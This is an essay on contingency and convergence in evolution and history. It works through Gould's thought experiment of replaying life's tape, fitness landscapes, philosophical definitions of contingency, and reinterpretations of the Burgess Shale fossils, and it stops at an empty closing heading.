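# Replaying the tape of history: contingency and convergence in evolution and technology

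## Gould's thought experiment and the question it raises

Replaying the tape of history is a thought experiment in which some long process, such as the evolution of animals, runs a second time from an earlier state. If the second run came out much like the first, then the first was more or less bound to happen. If it came out differently, the present world is one of many that were possible. In this debate, contingency means that an outcome depends on events that could have gone otherwise, and convergence means that independent lineages, societies or inventors arrive at similar outcomes.

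The tape metaphor comes from Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist and essayist. In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) imagines rewinding the tape, as on a cassette recorder, to any past time and place, and making sure to "thoroughly erase everything that actually happened". He chose the sea floor of some 530 million years ago, home of the animals preserved in the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia. He would then let the tape run again and "see if the repetition looks at all ...". The erasing matters because a replay that kept any trace of the first run would be a poor test of whether that run had to happen.

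Gould wrote that any replay would take evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken", and he doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again. As a rough illustration, he imagined a hundred animal designs at the start, of which ten survive to found all later life. If those ten survive because they are better built, they survive in every replay, but if they survive by luck, each replay draws a different ten from about 17 trillion possible combinations. Gould allowed that some groups may have had an advantage, though he saw no way to identify it, and he leaned towards luck.

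Gould thought each step in life's history has causes and is not merely random, so a historian looking back on the replay could explain it as well as the actual course of events. But nobody could predict the ending at the start, because the path runs through thousands of improbable stages. Gould was less consistent about where the replay begins. In one place he reruns the tape "from an identical starting point", and in another he asks the reader to alter an early event slightly and watch the consequences spread. The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, similarly distinguishes two senses of contingency, unpredictability from a single starting point and dependence on which starting point actually occurred.

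Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould relied on, had already raised the idea of a rerun in a 1985 monograph on *Wiwaxia*, a small sea animal covered in scales and spines. *Wiwaxia* may have been a close cousin of the molluscs, the group that includes snails, clams and squid. Wiwaxiids died out and molluscs flourished, but Conway Morris questioned explanations such as the wiwaxiids' need to moult to grow, when molluscs simply add to their shells. He pointed out that insects and roundworms belong to groups that also moult, and those groups are arguably the most successful of all. If the wiwaxiids had won, biologists would now be citing moulting as an advantage. He concluded that if the clock went back and animals diversified again, the successful body plans might include wiwaxiids in place of molluscs.

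Conway Morris later took the other side, arguing in *Life's Solution* (2003) and again in *Evolution* (2010) that evolution is "remarkably predictable" because unrelated lineages keep arriving at the same solutions and few workable ones exist. On this view, "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability".

The same question applies to any long chain of events. Nearly everyone who types English uses the QWERTY layout, which reached the market on mechanical typewriters in the 1870s. A rerun from 1860 might produce typewriters again but with a different order of letters, though economists still dispute whether it would. Gould's own political example was the American Civil War. He once believed that the North's larger population and industry all but guaranteed its victory, but historians persuaded him otherwise. The South needed only to hold its borders until the North grew tired,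 and a determined minority can sometimes win such a war. Gould suggested that if American history were rerun with a few small changes from the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, or even from the first shots at Fort Sumter in 1861, the South might win. Past a certain point, its victory might look as relentless as its actual defeat.

### What repeats in evolution and what does not

Biology is the best place to start on this question, because biologists know which processes produce the outcome and can say whether each one would repeat. An organism inherits its genes, stretches of DNA that affect how it grows and works, and many genes exist in more than one version. An organism's genotype is the combination of versions it carries. Evolution, at its simplest, is change over the generations in how common the different versions are. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*,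 trace this change to four processes.

Mutation is a change in DNA, such as a copying error. Recombination shuffles DNA from different individuals into new combinations, as in sexual reproduction. Both create genetic variation, and natural selection and genetic drift then change how common each variant is. Natural selection occurs when some genotypes consistently survive and reproduce more than others because they suit their surroundings better. Genetic drift is random change in how common gene versions are, caused by luck in which individuals breed. For example, a well-adapted animal may drown before it has young. Drift alone can make two populations that began alike diverge. Beatty illustrates this with a computer simulation in which two populations of a hundred start out the same and end up different without any selection.

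Of the four, only selection is deterministic, in the sense that the same genotypes in the same environment will tend to do better every time. The other three are matters of chance, though they may still have causes. Blount and colleagues note that a particle of ultraviolet light may strike DNA at a particular spot and produce a particular mutation. No usable theory of evolution, however, could track every such particle.

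The two kinds of process behave very differently on a replay. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring than their rivals. When it first appears, only one individual carries it, and its survival depends mostly on luck. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that in a large population such a mutation escapes early loss with a probability of roughly twice its advantage. That is 2 percent here, so the mutation vanishes in about 49 replays out of 50, even though it is beneficial. Now suppose the replay starts later, when the carriers already make up 1 percent of a population of a million. With 10,000 carriers, the mutation is almost certain to survive. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 percent each generation, rising from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1 in about 920 generations. Practically every replay from that point gives the same result in nearly the same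 time.

Selection is therefore the repeatable part of evolution, but it can act only on variants that mutation and recombination have produced and that drift has not removed. How much these chance processes matter in the long run depends on whether an early accident rules out later outcomes.

### One peak or several

Biologists usually think about this using an adaptive landscape. Each point on the landscape is a genotype, and neighbouring points differ by a single mutation. Height represents fitness, the average reproductive success of that genotype in a given environment. Selection pushes a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it.

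The smallest interesting landscape has two possible mutations, A and B, and so four genotypes. The invented figures below give the fitness of each genotype, with the original set at 1.

| Genotype | First landscape | Second landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| B only | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| A and B | 1.08 | 0.95 |

In the first landscape, each mutation helps whether or not the other is present. By chance, some replays will acquire A first and others B, and some will take much longer than others, but every route leads uphill to the genotype with both mutations. That genotype is the only peak, so all the replays reach it given enough time.

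The second landscape differs in one number, so that A and B each help alone but do harm together. This is an instance of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. The landscape now has two peaks, and a population that acquires either mutation first stays there, because adding the other would lower its fitness. By Haldane's rule, a mutation's chance of survival is proportional to its advantage, and the advantages of A and B are in the ratio 5 to 3. If the two mutations arise equally often, and rarely enough that one has spread before the next appears, about five replays in eight end with A and three in eight with B. Selection works in the same way in both columns and with the same strength at the first step. In the second, it still prevents replays from settling for long on the original genotype or the one with both mutations, but the chance timing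 of mutations determines which peak a replay reaches.

The populations that end with B are also less fit than they could be. Selection cannot move them to the higher peak, because they would have to lose B and gain A, and either change alone lowers fitness. A small population might drift across the dip, and a large one might very rarely cross it if both mutations occur in the same individual. Recombination does not help here, because crossing an A carrier with a B carrier can produce the bad combination, whereas in the first landscape the same crossing would speed up adaptation.

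The length of the replay therefore matters as well as its starting point. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (2015) warns that populations that converge on a nearby peak over a short period may not reach the highest one over a longer period. Conversely, replays that look different after a short run may only be at different stages of the same climb.

Earlier mutations can thus raise or lower the prospects of later ones, and Blount (2017), in *American Scientist*, compares this with the way events shape human history. In February 1933 Giuseppe Zangara fired at Franklin Roosevelt, then president-elect, from 25 feet away. He missed because a woman sharing his wobbly bench jostled it at the right moment. Some later events in American politics were possible only because Roosevelt survived. The comparison is limited, however, because human history has no clear counterpart to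 natural selection, which can steadily move populations with many different starting points towards the same outcome.

Real landscapes are much harder to draw than a table of four numbers. A bacterium's DNA can mutate at millions of positions, so the map has an enormous number of directions. The landscape also changes with the environment, and hills can turn into valleys. Blount and colleagues add that the picture leaves out development, the process by which a genotype becomes a body. The picture is still useful, mainly because it replaces a vague question about fate and chance with questions researchers can investigate: how many peaks are there, how far apart are they, and do they differ in any way that matters?

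### How finely to describe the outcome

Whether two peaks count as different outcomes depends on how finely we describe them, and most of the later disputes depend on this grain of description. At a coarse grain, an eye is an organ that forms an image, and several groups of animals have evolved one. At a finer grain, it is a particular piece of anatomy, which in many vertebrates includes a ring of bone that supports the eyeball. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, point out that insects and squid could not have evolved that ring under any selection pressure, since their lineages do not make internal bone. In a replay without vertebrates, eyes could therefore be common without any having the bony ring, and the tape would have repeated itself at the coarse grain but not at the finer one.

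A third grain is genetic. The eyes of vertebrates, squid and insects differ greatly in structure, yet some of the same regulatory genes, which switch other genes on and off, take part in building all of them. Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation with a simple model in which the activity levels of the regulatory genes are the unknowns and each trait that selection favours is an equation. With fewer equations than unknowns there are infinitely many solutions, so two lineages can evolve the same trait with quite different patterns of gene activity. As the number of traits approaches the number of genes, the solutions narrow towards one. In their simulations, lineages that had first drifted apart ended with more similar gene activity as selection acted on more traits at once. The effect weakened when the researchers also let the influence of each gene on each trait evolve. So a repeat at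 the coarse grain may or may not bring a repeat at the fine one, and in this model that depends on how many traits selection acts on relative to the number of genes.

In Gould's lottery, the probability of a repeat depends heavily on how specifically we define the outcome. If survival is a fair draw of ten designs from a hundred, the chance that a replay picks the same ten is 1 in 17 trillion. The chance that any particular design survives, such as the one that led to vertebrates, is 1 in 10. If twenty of the hundred designs could each have given rise to a fast predator with good eyes, at least one of them survives in about nine replays out of ten. The 1-in-17-trillion figure shows that the exact set of animals would almost certainly not return, which hardly anyone disputes, but it is not evidence about whether predators, eyes or brains would evolve again.

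Part of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris disappears once we specify the level of detail at which we compare outcomes. Conway Morris can accept Gould's claim that no outcome would ever occur twice in the same way. But Gould also thought the chance "vanishingly small" that anything like human intelligence would evolve again, while Conway Morris thinks the evolution of something very like a human is inevitable. These two claims describe outcomes at nearly the same level of detail, and they cannot both be right.

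## What it means to call an outcome contingent

Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* separates two senses of contingency, unpredictability and causal dependence, and either can hold without the other. Even if both sides agree on how finely to describe an outcome and ask whether animals with human-like intelligence would evolve again, the answer "no" can rest on either sense.

Gould's lottery among the Cambrian animals is an example of unpredictability, in which one starting state can lead to several outcomes, but the idea is older. Wong, in *This View of Contingent Life*, traces it to Charles Darwin's 1862 book on orchids. Darwin thought British orchids shared much the same environment, yet some species lure insects close enough to attach pollen to them, while others shoot pollen at any insect that sets off a trigger. He explained that different variations had arisen by chance in different lineages,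 so selection had different material to act on. The word "unpredictability" can wrongly suggest that the claim is about human ignorance. The philosopher Derek Turner prefers "causal insufficiency", meaning that the starting state is not enough to bring about one particular result.

Beatty illustrates causal dependence with whales and fish. Neither has legs, which suits both to swimming, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis, which selection for life in water has not removed. Gould called such inherited limits on the available variation "historical constraints".

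Beatty also describes a case with neither kind of contingency. A marble released inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom every time it is released from the same point, and also when it is released from a different one. If selection worked like the bowl, a given environment would always produce the same form, whatever the ancestors were like. Gould's two claims together imply that selection does not work this way.

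An outcome can depend causally on an earlier chance event. For example, which mutation happens to occur first can determine which of two fitness peaks a population climbs. Beatty therefore combines chance and causal dependence, calling an outcome contingent when earlier states are necessary for it, or nearly so, but not sufficient. Whales could not have evolved without four-legged ancestors, but most four-legged animals did not give rise to whales.

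### The same start or a slightly different one

Gould switched between the two kinds of replay more than once. In a 1979 letter to the palaeontologist Thomas Schopf, he agreed that life would probably turn out totally differently "if we started again from the same initial conditions", but near the end of *Wonderful Life* he imagines a replay "altered by an apparently insignificant jot or tittle at the outset". In *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, Wong suggests that Gould switched because what mattered to him was that the ending would probably differ.

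Beatty thinks the choice between the two versions matters a great deal. In a 2017 essay, also titled *Replaying Life's Tape*, he defends the identical version and makes two objections to the altered one. The first is that the altered version needs a change at the moment the tape restarts, and nothing explains where the change comes from, so someone would have to intervene from outside to make it. In the identical version, small differences arise by chance after the restart and then grow. Beatty compares this with the film *Run Lola Run*, in which the heroine repeatedly takes the same phone call and starts running, and chance events along the way lead to very different endings.

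His other objection concerns *Pikaia*, a small Burgess animal that Gould thought might be an ancestor of the vertebrates. To test its importance, a supporter of the altered version would presumably restart the tape with *Pikaia* already extinct and see whether vertebrates appeared. That could show that vertebrates depended on *Pikaia*, but Gould also wanted to know whether *Pikaia* survived by luck. The edit removes its survival from the replay, so in Beatty's words it "buries the question and tampers with the evidence".

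Defenders of the altered version usually speak of sensitivity to initial conditions, meaning that small early differences lead to large later ones. Such sensitivity is compatible with determinism, the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. If determinism is true, a replay identical in every detail must end the same way. Turner (2015), in *Historical Contingency and the Explanation of Evolutionary Trends*, therefore worries that the identical version comes close to asserting indeterminism, which he regards as more a metaphysical question than a scientific one.

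Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, shows how a determinist can allow for alternatives without miracles. Any description of the past that a historian can give fits many exact states of the world. For example, the statement that someone tried to assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 is true of worlds in which he dies and worlds in which he survives. Under determinism, each exact state has only one future, but the description is compatible with several.

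Bouterse's argument answers the objection about miracles. Two bacterial populations may have the same genes and the same food but differ in the positions of their molecules, which could be enough to produce different mutations. A replay can therefore start from conditions that are identical in a biologist's description but slightly different in a physicist's more detailed one.

The objection about luck is harder to answer. Knowing that a small difference would have killed off *Pikaia* does not tell us how often such a difference would occur. A defender of sensitivity has to say in what share of the possible exact starts *Pikaia* dies. But that share is the probability of extinction from a given coarse start, which is what Beatty wanted the identical version to reveal. The two sides can then use the same probabilities without settling whether determinism is true. Ereshefsky and Turner point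 out in *Historicity and explanation* that a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads even if physical causes determine every toss.

### Contingency as a matter of degree

Few people think that everything in history was inevitable or that nothing was, so a useful definition should allow for degrees. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, proposes that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. This separates necessity from causation, since every step towards a war may have a cause even if a small change early on might have prevented the war. Her later chapter, *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability that also depend on how we describe the event. She argues in *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (2016) that what-if claims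 depend on the description used but are still objective, and that evidence can count for or against them.

Eric Desjardins, another philosopher of biology, focuses on the path a process takes rather than its starting point. On his account, history matters when several past states were possible, several outcomes were possible, and the probability of an outcome depends on which past state occurred. Ereshefsky and Turner illustrate this with a branching tree in which state A leads to B1 or B2 with equal probability, and B1 leads to C1 or C2 with equal probability. If C1 can be reached only through B1, its probability starting from A is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the probability of B1 falls to 0.2, that of C1 falls to 0.1. The probability of C1 is 0.5 once B1 has happened and 0 once B2 has happened. The process is path dependent because two runs that both start at A can have different chances of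 reaching C1, depending on what happened along the way.

Wong points out that some definitions of path dependence used in economics do not require more than one possible ending. An early event may change the odds at the next stage even if every route eventually leads to the same outcome. Writers also measure degrees of contingency differently. Ben-Menahem's measure depends on how small a change at the start is enough to produce a different outcome. A measure in a 2018 paper by the philosopher Lewis also considers how widely the outcomes spread. If a tiny change replaces one beetle with an almost identical beetle, contingency is high on Ben-Menahem's measure and low on Lewis's.

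Wong mainly objects that an outcome can depend on the past, or be very sensitive to it, and still be almost inevitable. In his example, a train from St Pancras station in London has to pass through Lille to reach Paris, so arriving in Paris depends on having been in Lille. The destination is also sensitive to a small change, because a few steps towards the wrong platform could take a passenger to Amsterdam. Yet passengers rarely end up in the wrong city, because the signs and announcements are reliable. Similarly, dropping a marble on the left side of a bowl with two hollows, rather than the right, would change which hollow it ends up in, but the person dropping it is right-handed and almost always does so on the right.

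Wong defines a contingent outcome as one whose objective probability is neither 0 nor 1 within a stated range of scenarios, which he calls the modal range. The lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. Suppose one route to an outcome consists of three events in a row, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, each given that the one before has occurred. The probability of the whole chain is 0.072, and it rises to 0.18 once the first event has happened. If other routes lead to the same outcome, its total probability includes theirs as well.

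Wong's definition takes account of how likely an outcome was, which the phrase "could have been otherwise" does not. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, calls that phrase the minimal sense of contingency and notes that biologists usually also mean that the outcome was unlikely. He adds that a week of discussion among historians, philosophers and scientists did not settle the definition. However, Wong's single probability cannot distinguish Beatty's two senses. An outcome might occur in half of all replays because each replay is like a coin toss, or because half of the replays begin from a state that guarantees it.

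Beatty's later work ties historical narrative to outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Ereshefsky and Turner disagree, citing work on human history in which a long process with many stages has a highly probable result, such as the theory that all empires go through cycles of chronic instability. On their view, a detailed story of how something came about is not evidence that it could easily have failed to happen. They also think a historical explanation should follow a continuing subject along a path, not merely cite a starting condition.

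McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, ask what produces contingency. Gould wanted to show that natural selection within populations cannot explain the large-scale pattern of life. Contingency alone does not show this, because selection can itself produce contingent outcomes. For example, one explanation for why many primates see colour with three pigments is that this helped their ancestors find ripe fruit. On that account, three-colour vision spread by selection only because it was heritable and arose after those ancestors had begun to live on fruit. A different order of events could have led to a different outcome without any process beyond selection.

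McConwell and Currie therefore want any claim about contingency to name both a pattern and the process responsible for it. Beatty mainly discusses mutation within populations, while Turner discusses the role of chance in which species survive, so they may be explaining different patterns. Claims about convergence need the same care. Some marsupials, including the quokka, a small relative of the kangaroo, also have three-colour vision, but quokkas eat grass and leaves, so the fruit explanation does not seem to fit them. At least one other marsupial appears to use a different range of pigments from ours. Whether this counts as the same outcome depends on how it is described, as Inkpen and Turner, among others, had argued about convergence in general.

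### Measuring the two senses

We can measure unpredictability and causal dependence separately. Let P(outcome | start) be the probability of an outcome when history is replayed from a given start, which is a state described at a stated level of detail. Unpredictability is how spread out these probabilities are over the possible outcomes from one start, and causal dependence is how much they differ between starts.

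Both can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If an outcome has probability p and the only alternative has probability 1 − p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when either result is certain.

Suppose there are two equally likely starts, X and Y, and two possible outcomes. From X, the first outcome has a 90 percent chance and the second has a 10 percent chance. From Y, the chances are reversed. Someone who does not know the start can only give each outcome a probability of one half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the start reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. This remaining uncertainty measures unpredictability, and the reduction of about 0.53 bits measures the outcome's causal dependence on the start.

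The table compares this example with four others, all with two equally likely starts.

| Case | Chance of the first outcome from X | Chance from Y | Bits left once the start is known | Bits the start supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Pure luck | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly the start | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Only the start | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| X necessary but not sufficient | 60% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.40 |

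In the three middle rows, the first outcome has an overall probability of one half, so Wong's measure would rate them as equally contingent. But they would look very different in an experiment, where replays from a single start would all agree in the "only the start" case and split evenly in the "pure luck" case. Beatty's combined notion corresponds to the last row, where the outcome never occurs from Y and occurs in only three-fifths of replays from X.

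The number of bits also depends on how common each start is. If 99 replays in 100 begin from X, the start in the 90/10 example supplies only about 0.02 bits because it hardly ever varies, as with the right-handed person and the marble. Yet moving from X to Y still lowers the chance of the first outcome by 80 percentage points. Bits measure how much of the variation among replays comes from their starts, while the gap in percentage points measures how much changing the start would change the chance of an outcome. Anyone who claims causal dependence should specify which of these they mean. Both measures also assume that the experimenter chooses the start. In records of the past, a third factor may have influenced both the start and the outcome, so a difference between the probabilities need not show that one caused the other.

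### Robust and fragile outcomes

A perturbation is a small change to the starting state or to an early event. An outcome is robust if its probability barely changes under a given set of perturbations, and fragile if it changes a lot. There is no natural cut-off between the two, so it is better to report the change in percentage points than just the label.

An outcome can be robust to a change without being likely. In the "pure luck" row of the table, switching from X to Y leaves the chance of the first outcome at 50 percent, so the outcome is robust to that switch even though nobody could predict it. An outcome is close to inevitable only if its probability is both high and robust.

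Whether an outcome is robust also depends on how specifically we describe it. In the bowl with two hollows, "the marble ends in the left hollow" is fragile because it depends on which side the marble starts from, while "the marble ends at the bottom" is robust because either hollow counts. Similarly, a general European war might have happened even if Franz Ferdinand had survived, but a war set off by his murder could not have. Bouterse makes the related point that a determinist can call the First World War inevitable if it also happens in nearby worlds where the archduke lives.

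Contingency also depends on the time horizon. Suppose a system has two possible states and a 10 percent chance of switching at each step. After one step, the chances are 90/10 from one start and 10/90 from the other, as in the example above. After ten steps they are about 55/45 and 45/55, because repeated switching has nearly erased the effect of the start. The system's state is therefore fragile over one step and fairly robust over ten. In other systems, the difference between starts is too small to notice at first and grows with time. A random process can also have a fixed end. In a case McConwell and Currie mention, lineages go extinct in random order until none remain, so chance affects which lineage goes next but not the final result.

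Finally, a claim of robustness has to specify which perturbations it covers. Beatty's marble reaches the bottom from any point inside the lip, but not from outside the bowl. Wong reads Conway Morris as making a similarly limited claim, that something like humans would evolve across many different histories once life on Earth had begun. Conway Morris leaves open whether life was bound to begin, so his claim does not cover changes that would have prevented life from starting.

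## The Burgess Shale and survival by lottery

Gould's doubt that anything like human intelligence would evolve again rested largely on the fossils of the Burgess Shale, which Charles Walcott, head of the Smithsonian Institution, discovered in 1909. Geologists now date its animals to about 508 million years ago, in the middle of the Cambrian period, somewhat later than Gould did. The rock preserves soft bodies, which ordinary fossil beds rarely do. Conway Morris estimated that an ordinary bed would have preserved only about 14 percent of the Burgess genera and perhaps 2 percent of the individual animals.

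Walcott placed his finds in living groups. He classified *Opabinia*, a long-bodied swimming animal with flaps down its sides, as a crustacean, though he conceded that its head had none of the usual crustacean appendages. After he died in 1927, researchers did little with the collection for decades. *Extraordinary fossils reveal the nature of Cambrian life* (Briggs, 2015) is a participant's account of what happened next. Harry Whittington, an English trilobite expert, joined new Canadian expeditions to the site in 1966 and 1967 and took the project to Cambridge, where Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris were his graduate students. Whittington cut away rock with a modified dental drill, photographed the fossils under ultraviolet light from several angles, and published detailed drawings beside the photographs so that others could check his interpretations.

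Whittington expected *Opabinia* to be an arthropod, a member of the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, so he looked for jointed legs. He found none, but he did find five eyes and a long flexible proboscis. When he showed a preliminary reconstruction at a conference in Oxford in 1972, the audience burst out laughing. In his 1975 monograph he left the animal outside every living group. Conway Morris then described several more puzzling animals, including *Hallucigenia*, a small worm-like creature that he reconstructed as walking on stiff spines. In 1985 Whittington and Briggs added *Anomalocaris*, a giant predator.

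Gould called these animals "weird wonders". Each looked like the only known member of an extinct phylum, a group of the same rank as the arthropods or the molluscs.

### Gould's argument and its arithmetic

Gould argued that the Cambrian seas held fewer species than modern seas but a wider range of body designs, which palaeontologists call disparity. In his account, most of those designs soon died out, and later evolution produced many more species within the few that remained. He saw no evidence that the survivors were better built, so he attributed their survival largely to luck. In a rerun, *Pikaia*, which he considered a possible ancestor of the vertebrates, could therefore die out, and fish, mammals and humans would never evolve.

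Two runs of Gould's lottery, in which ten of a hundred designs survive, would almost never pick the same ten. A smaller example shows how many survivors two runs can still share. Suppose 25 lineages are equally fit and exactly 10 survive, drawn at random. A second run has only about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of picking the same ten. But each lineage has a 10/25, or 40 percent, chance of surviving, so two runs share 10 × 0.4 = 4 survivors on average, and about 79 percent of pairs share three, four or five.

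If the vertebrates depended on a single one of these lineages, they would be missing from 60 percent of runs. The remaining 40 percent chance is still much higher than the "vanishingly small" odds Gould gave for human-like intelligence. Odds that low require surviving many such draws in a row. Five draws would reduce the chance to about 1 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the 25 lineages were separate designs, that each later group depended on a single lineage, and that every lineage had an equal chance of surviving. Palaeontologists have since examined all three assumptions.

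### Weird wonders as early branches

The first assumption began to fail when researchers changed how they classified the fossils. Whittington had looked at how far *Opabinia* differed from living animals. He also accepted the zoologist Sidnie Manton's view that the main arthropod groups had evolved separately, so one more isolated lineage did not seem strange. Cladistics replaced this approach. It groups animals by the newly evolved features they share, however odd they otherwise look.

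In cladistics, the stem group of a living group consists of extinct relatives that branched off before the last common ancestor of its living members. *Velociraptor*, for example, is in the stem group of birds. It is more closely related to birds than to crocodiles, their nearest living relatives, but its lineage split off before the last common ancestor of modern birds lived. A stem-group animal typically has some features of the living group, lacks others, and has peculiarities of its own, so anyone who expects a complete set of modern features will think it belongs to no known group.

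In the 1990s Graham Budd, a former student of Conway Morris, placed *Opabinia* on the arthropod stem, just below *Anomalocaris*. *New opabiniid diversifies the weirdest wonders of the euarthropod stem group* (Pates, Wolfe and colleagues, 2022) describes the order in which arthropod features now seem to have appeared. Worm-like animals with soft, unjointed legs came first, followed by animals like *Opabinia*, which had swimming flaps with gills. *Anomalocaris* and its relatives were the first with hardened, jointed appendages, and a head built from several segments came later. *Hallucigenia*, first reconstructed upside down, belongs among the soft-legged animals. The paper also identifies a second animal of the *Opabinia* type, a 29-millimetre fossil from Utah that earlier workers had taken for a relative of *Anomalocaris*.

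*A New Stalked Filter-Feeder from the Middle Cambrian Burgess Shale* (O'Brien and Caron, 2012) reports that researchers have placed many of the roughly twenty Burgess animals they once could not classify on the stems of living groups. But it also describes a new tulip-shaped animal that O'Brien and Caron could not assign to any phylum, despite having 1,133 specimens.

Reclassifying the lineages changes what a lottery is likely to eliminate. If five of the 25 are early relatives of living arthropods, at least one of them survives in about 94 percent of runs, although the draw is as random as before. But if the only survivor of the five had *Opabinia*'s flaps and no jointed legs, its descendants might never have included anything like an insect.

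### Measuring the range of designs

Placing an animal on a stem does not make it less strange, so the new family trees could not show whether Cambrian disparity was unusually high. Researchers had to measure disparity directly. They usually describe each animal by a list of features, such as the number of head appendages, and count how many features differ between each pair. The more the animals differ, the greater the disparity. A thousand beetle species that differ in one feature out of a hundred have high diversity and low disparity.

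Briggs, Fortey and Wills (1992) applied this approach to arthropods in *Morphological disparity in the Cambrian* and found that living ones are about as varied as Cambrian ones. They blamed the contrary impression on a habit of setting aside as "problematic" any fossil that did not fit a classification designed for living animals. In *Disparity as an evolutionary index* (1994), they compared the two sets of arthropods using six measures, four that ignored evolutionary relationships and two that took them into account. None showed markedly greater disparity in the Cambrian.

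These results count against Gould's claim of an early peak, but they don't explain why Cambrian arthropods reached a modern range of designs so early, with far fewer species. *Clades reach highest morphological disparity early in their evolution* (2013) tested how general this pattern is, using 98 animal groups of various ages. For each group, the researchers worked out whether disparity was concentrated in the first or second half of its existence. Groups that ended at one of the five largest mass extinctions tended to be most varied late, as one would expect if a disaster cut them short. Among the other 63, significantly early disparity was three times as common as significantly late disparity. The pattern was no stronger in the Cambrian than afterwards, so early variety seems to be common in new groups and does not need a special Cambrian explanation.

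Deline, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of metazoan morphological disparity*, studied the animal kingdom as a whole. They agree that many groups were most varied at the start, but found that arthropods, molluscs, chordates (the phylum that includes vertebrates), echinoderms (starfish, sea urchins and their relatives) and segmented worms kept producing new kinds of body that went far beyond the Cambrian range. Animals' move onto land seems to have contributed. The researchers also found that the gaps between living phyla exist largely because intermediate forms died out.

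The pattern also depends on how disparity is measured. Deline, Thompson and colleagues, in *Evolution and Development at the Origin of a Phylum*, coded 366 genera of early echinoderms for 413 features. One measure of disparity, which mainly reflects the separation of the major body plans, rose steadily through the Cambrian and then levelled off. Another, which reflects the variety within those body plans, hardly rose in the Cambrian and then climbed steeply in the following period, the Ordovician. Gould's pattern can also hold for a single organ. Aria and Caron (2015), in *Cephalic and Limb Anatomy of a New Isoxyid from the Burgess Shale*, compared the frontmost appendages of 36 arthropods and their relatives and found the most variety among early branches such as *Anomalocaris* and its kin.

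Gould was right that animal designs varied widely very early and that extinction removed many of the forms between the surviving groups, but he was probably wrong that the total range of designs has shrunk since. Some of the strange designs also lasted a long time, with relatives of *Anomalocaris* surviving until at least the Devonian period, roughly 100 million years after the Burgess animals lived.

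### *Pikaia* and the new fossils

Mussini, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A new interpretation of Pikaia reveals the origins of the chordate body plan*, argue that earlier researchers had drawn *Pikaia* upside down. They identify a tube along one edge as the gut because it widens into the throat and contains sediment and what look like lumps of food. The tube had previously been described as a support or storage organ on the back. A dark strand along the other edge, previously described as a blood vessel on the belly, thickens at the front and branches into the tentacles, which suggests a nerve cord. Chordates have their nerve cord along the back, above the gut, so on this interpretation the edge once taken for the belly is the back.

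The zoologist Jon Mallatt, who had published on the old reconstruction, told CNN (2024) that *Pikaia* had "suddenly become a lot less weird". Some difficulties remain. The New York Times (2024) pointed out that in the new reconstruction the tentacles sprout from the underside of the head and the external gills wave above it, both of which are unusual. Mussini and colleagues also found no clear notochord, the stiffening rod typical of chordates, though they note that it often doesn't show up in fossils of undoubted chordates either.

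Their analysis puts *Pikaia* on the chordate stem, which makes it a side branch, and it also lived too late to be the ancestor of the vertebrates. Lerosey-Aubril and Ortega-Hernández (2024), in *A long-headed Cambrian soft-bodied vertebrate from the American Great Basin region*, list several Cambrian vertebrates, including *Myllokunmingia* from southern China, which lived roughly ten million years before the Burgess animals. If *Pikaia* had died out without descendants 508 million years ago, vertebrates would already have existed elsewhere. Gould's argument can be restated for the early chordates as a group, which were rare and may have been minor members of their communities, but it would then no longer depend on the fate of one species.

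Recent discoveries have filled in more of the early branches. *High-fidelity modular skeletons authenticate a Cambrian origin for Bryozoa* (2026) reports early Cambrian fossils of bryozoans, tiny colonial filter-feeders that had been conspicuously missing from the Cambrian record of the major phyla. Xinhua's *World's earliest cephalopod fossil discovered in China's Shaanxi Province* (2026) describes a shell a few millimetres long that extends the record of the squid and octopus group back about 30 million years, to 520 million years ago. *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs* (Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a variety of segmented animals from the lowest Cambrian rocks of southern China.

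By the time of the Burgess Shale, many of the groups that would later dominate had already existed for millions of years and had split into several branches, so one round of extinction was less likely to wipe out any of them. A replay starting 508 million years ago would also begin after much of the branching that Gould wanted to test.

The finds also show the risk of relying on a few sites. Mussini, Hagadorn and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary escalation in an exceptionally preserved Cambrian biota from the Grand Canyon*, point out that sites with soft-bodied fossils seldom formed in the well-oxygenated, food-rich waters where most animals live today. The Grand Canyon animals, which are 507 to 502 million years old, lived in such waters. An animal that is rare in the Burgess Shale may have been common elsewhere.

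### Was the draw fair?

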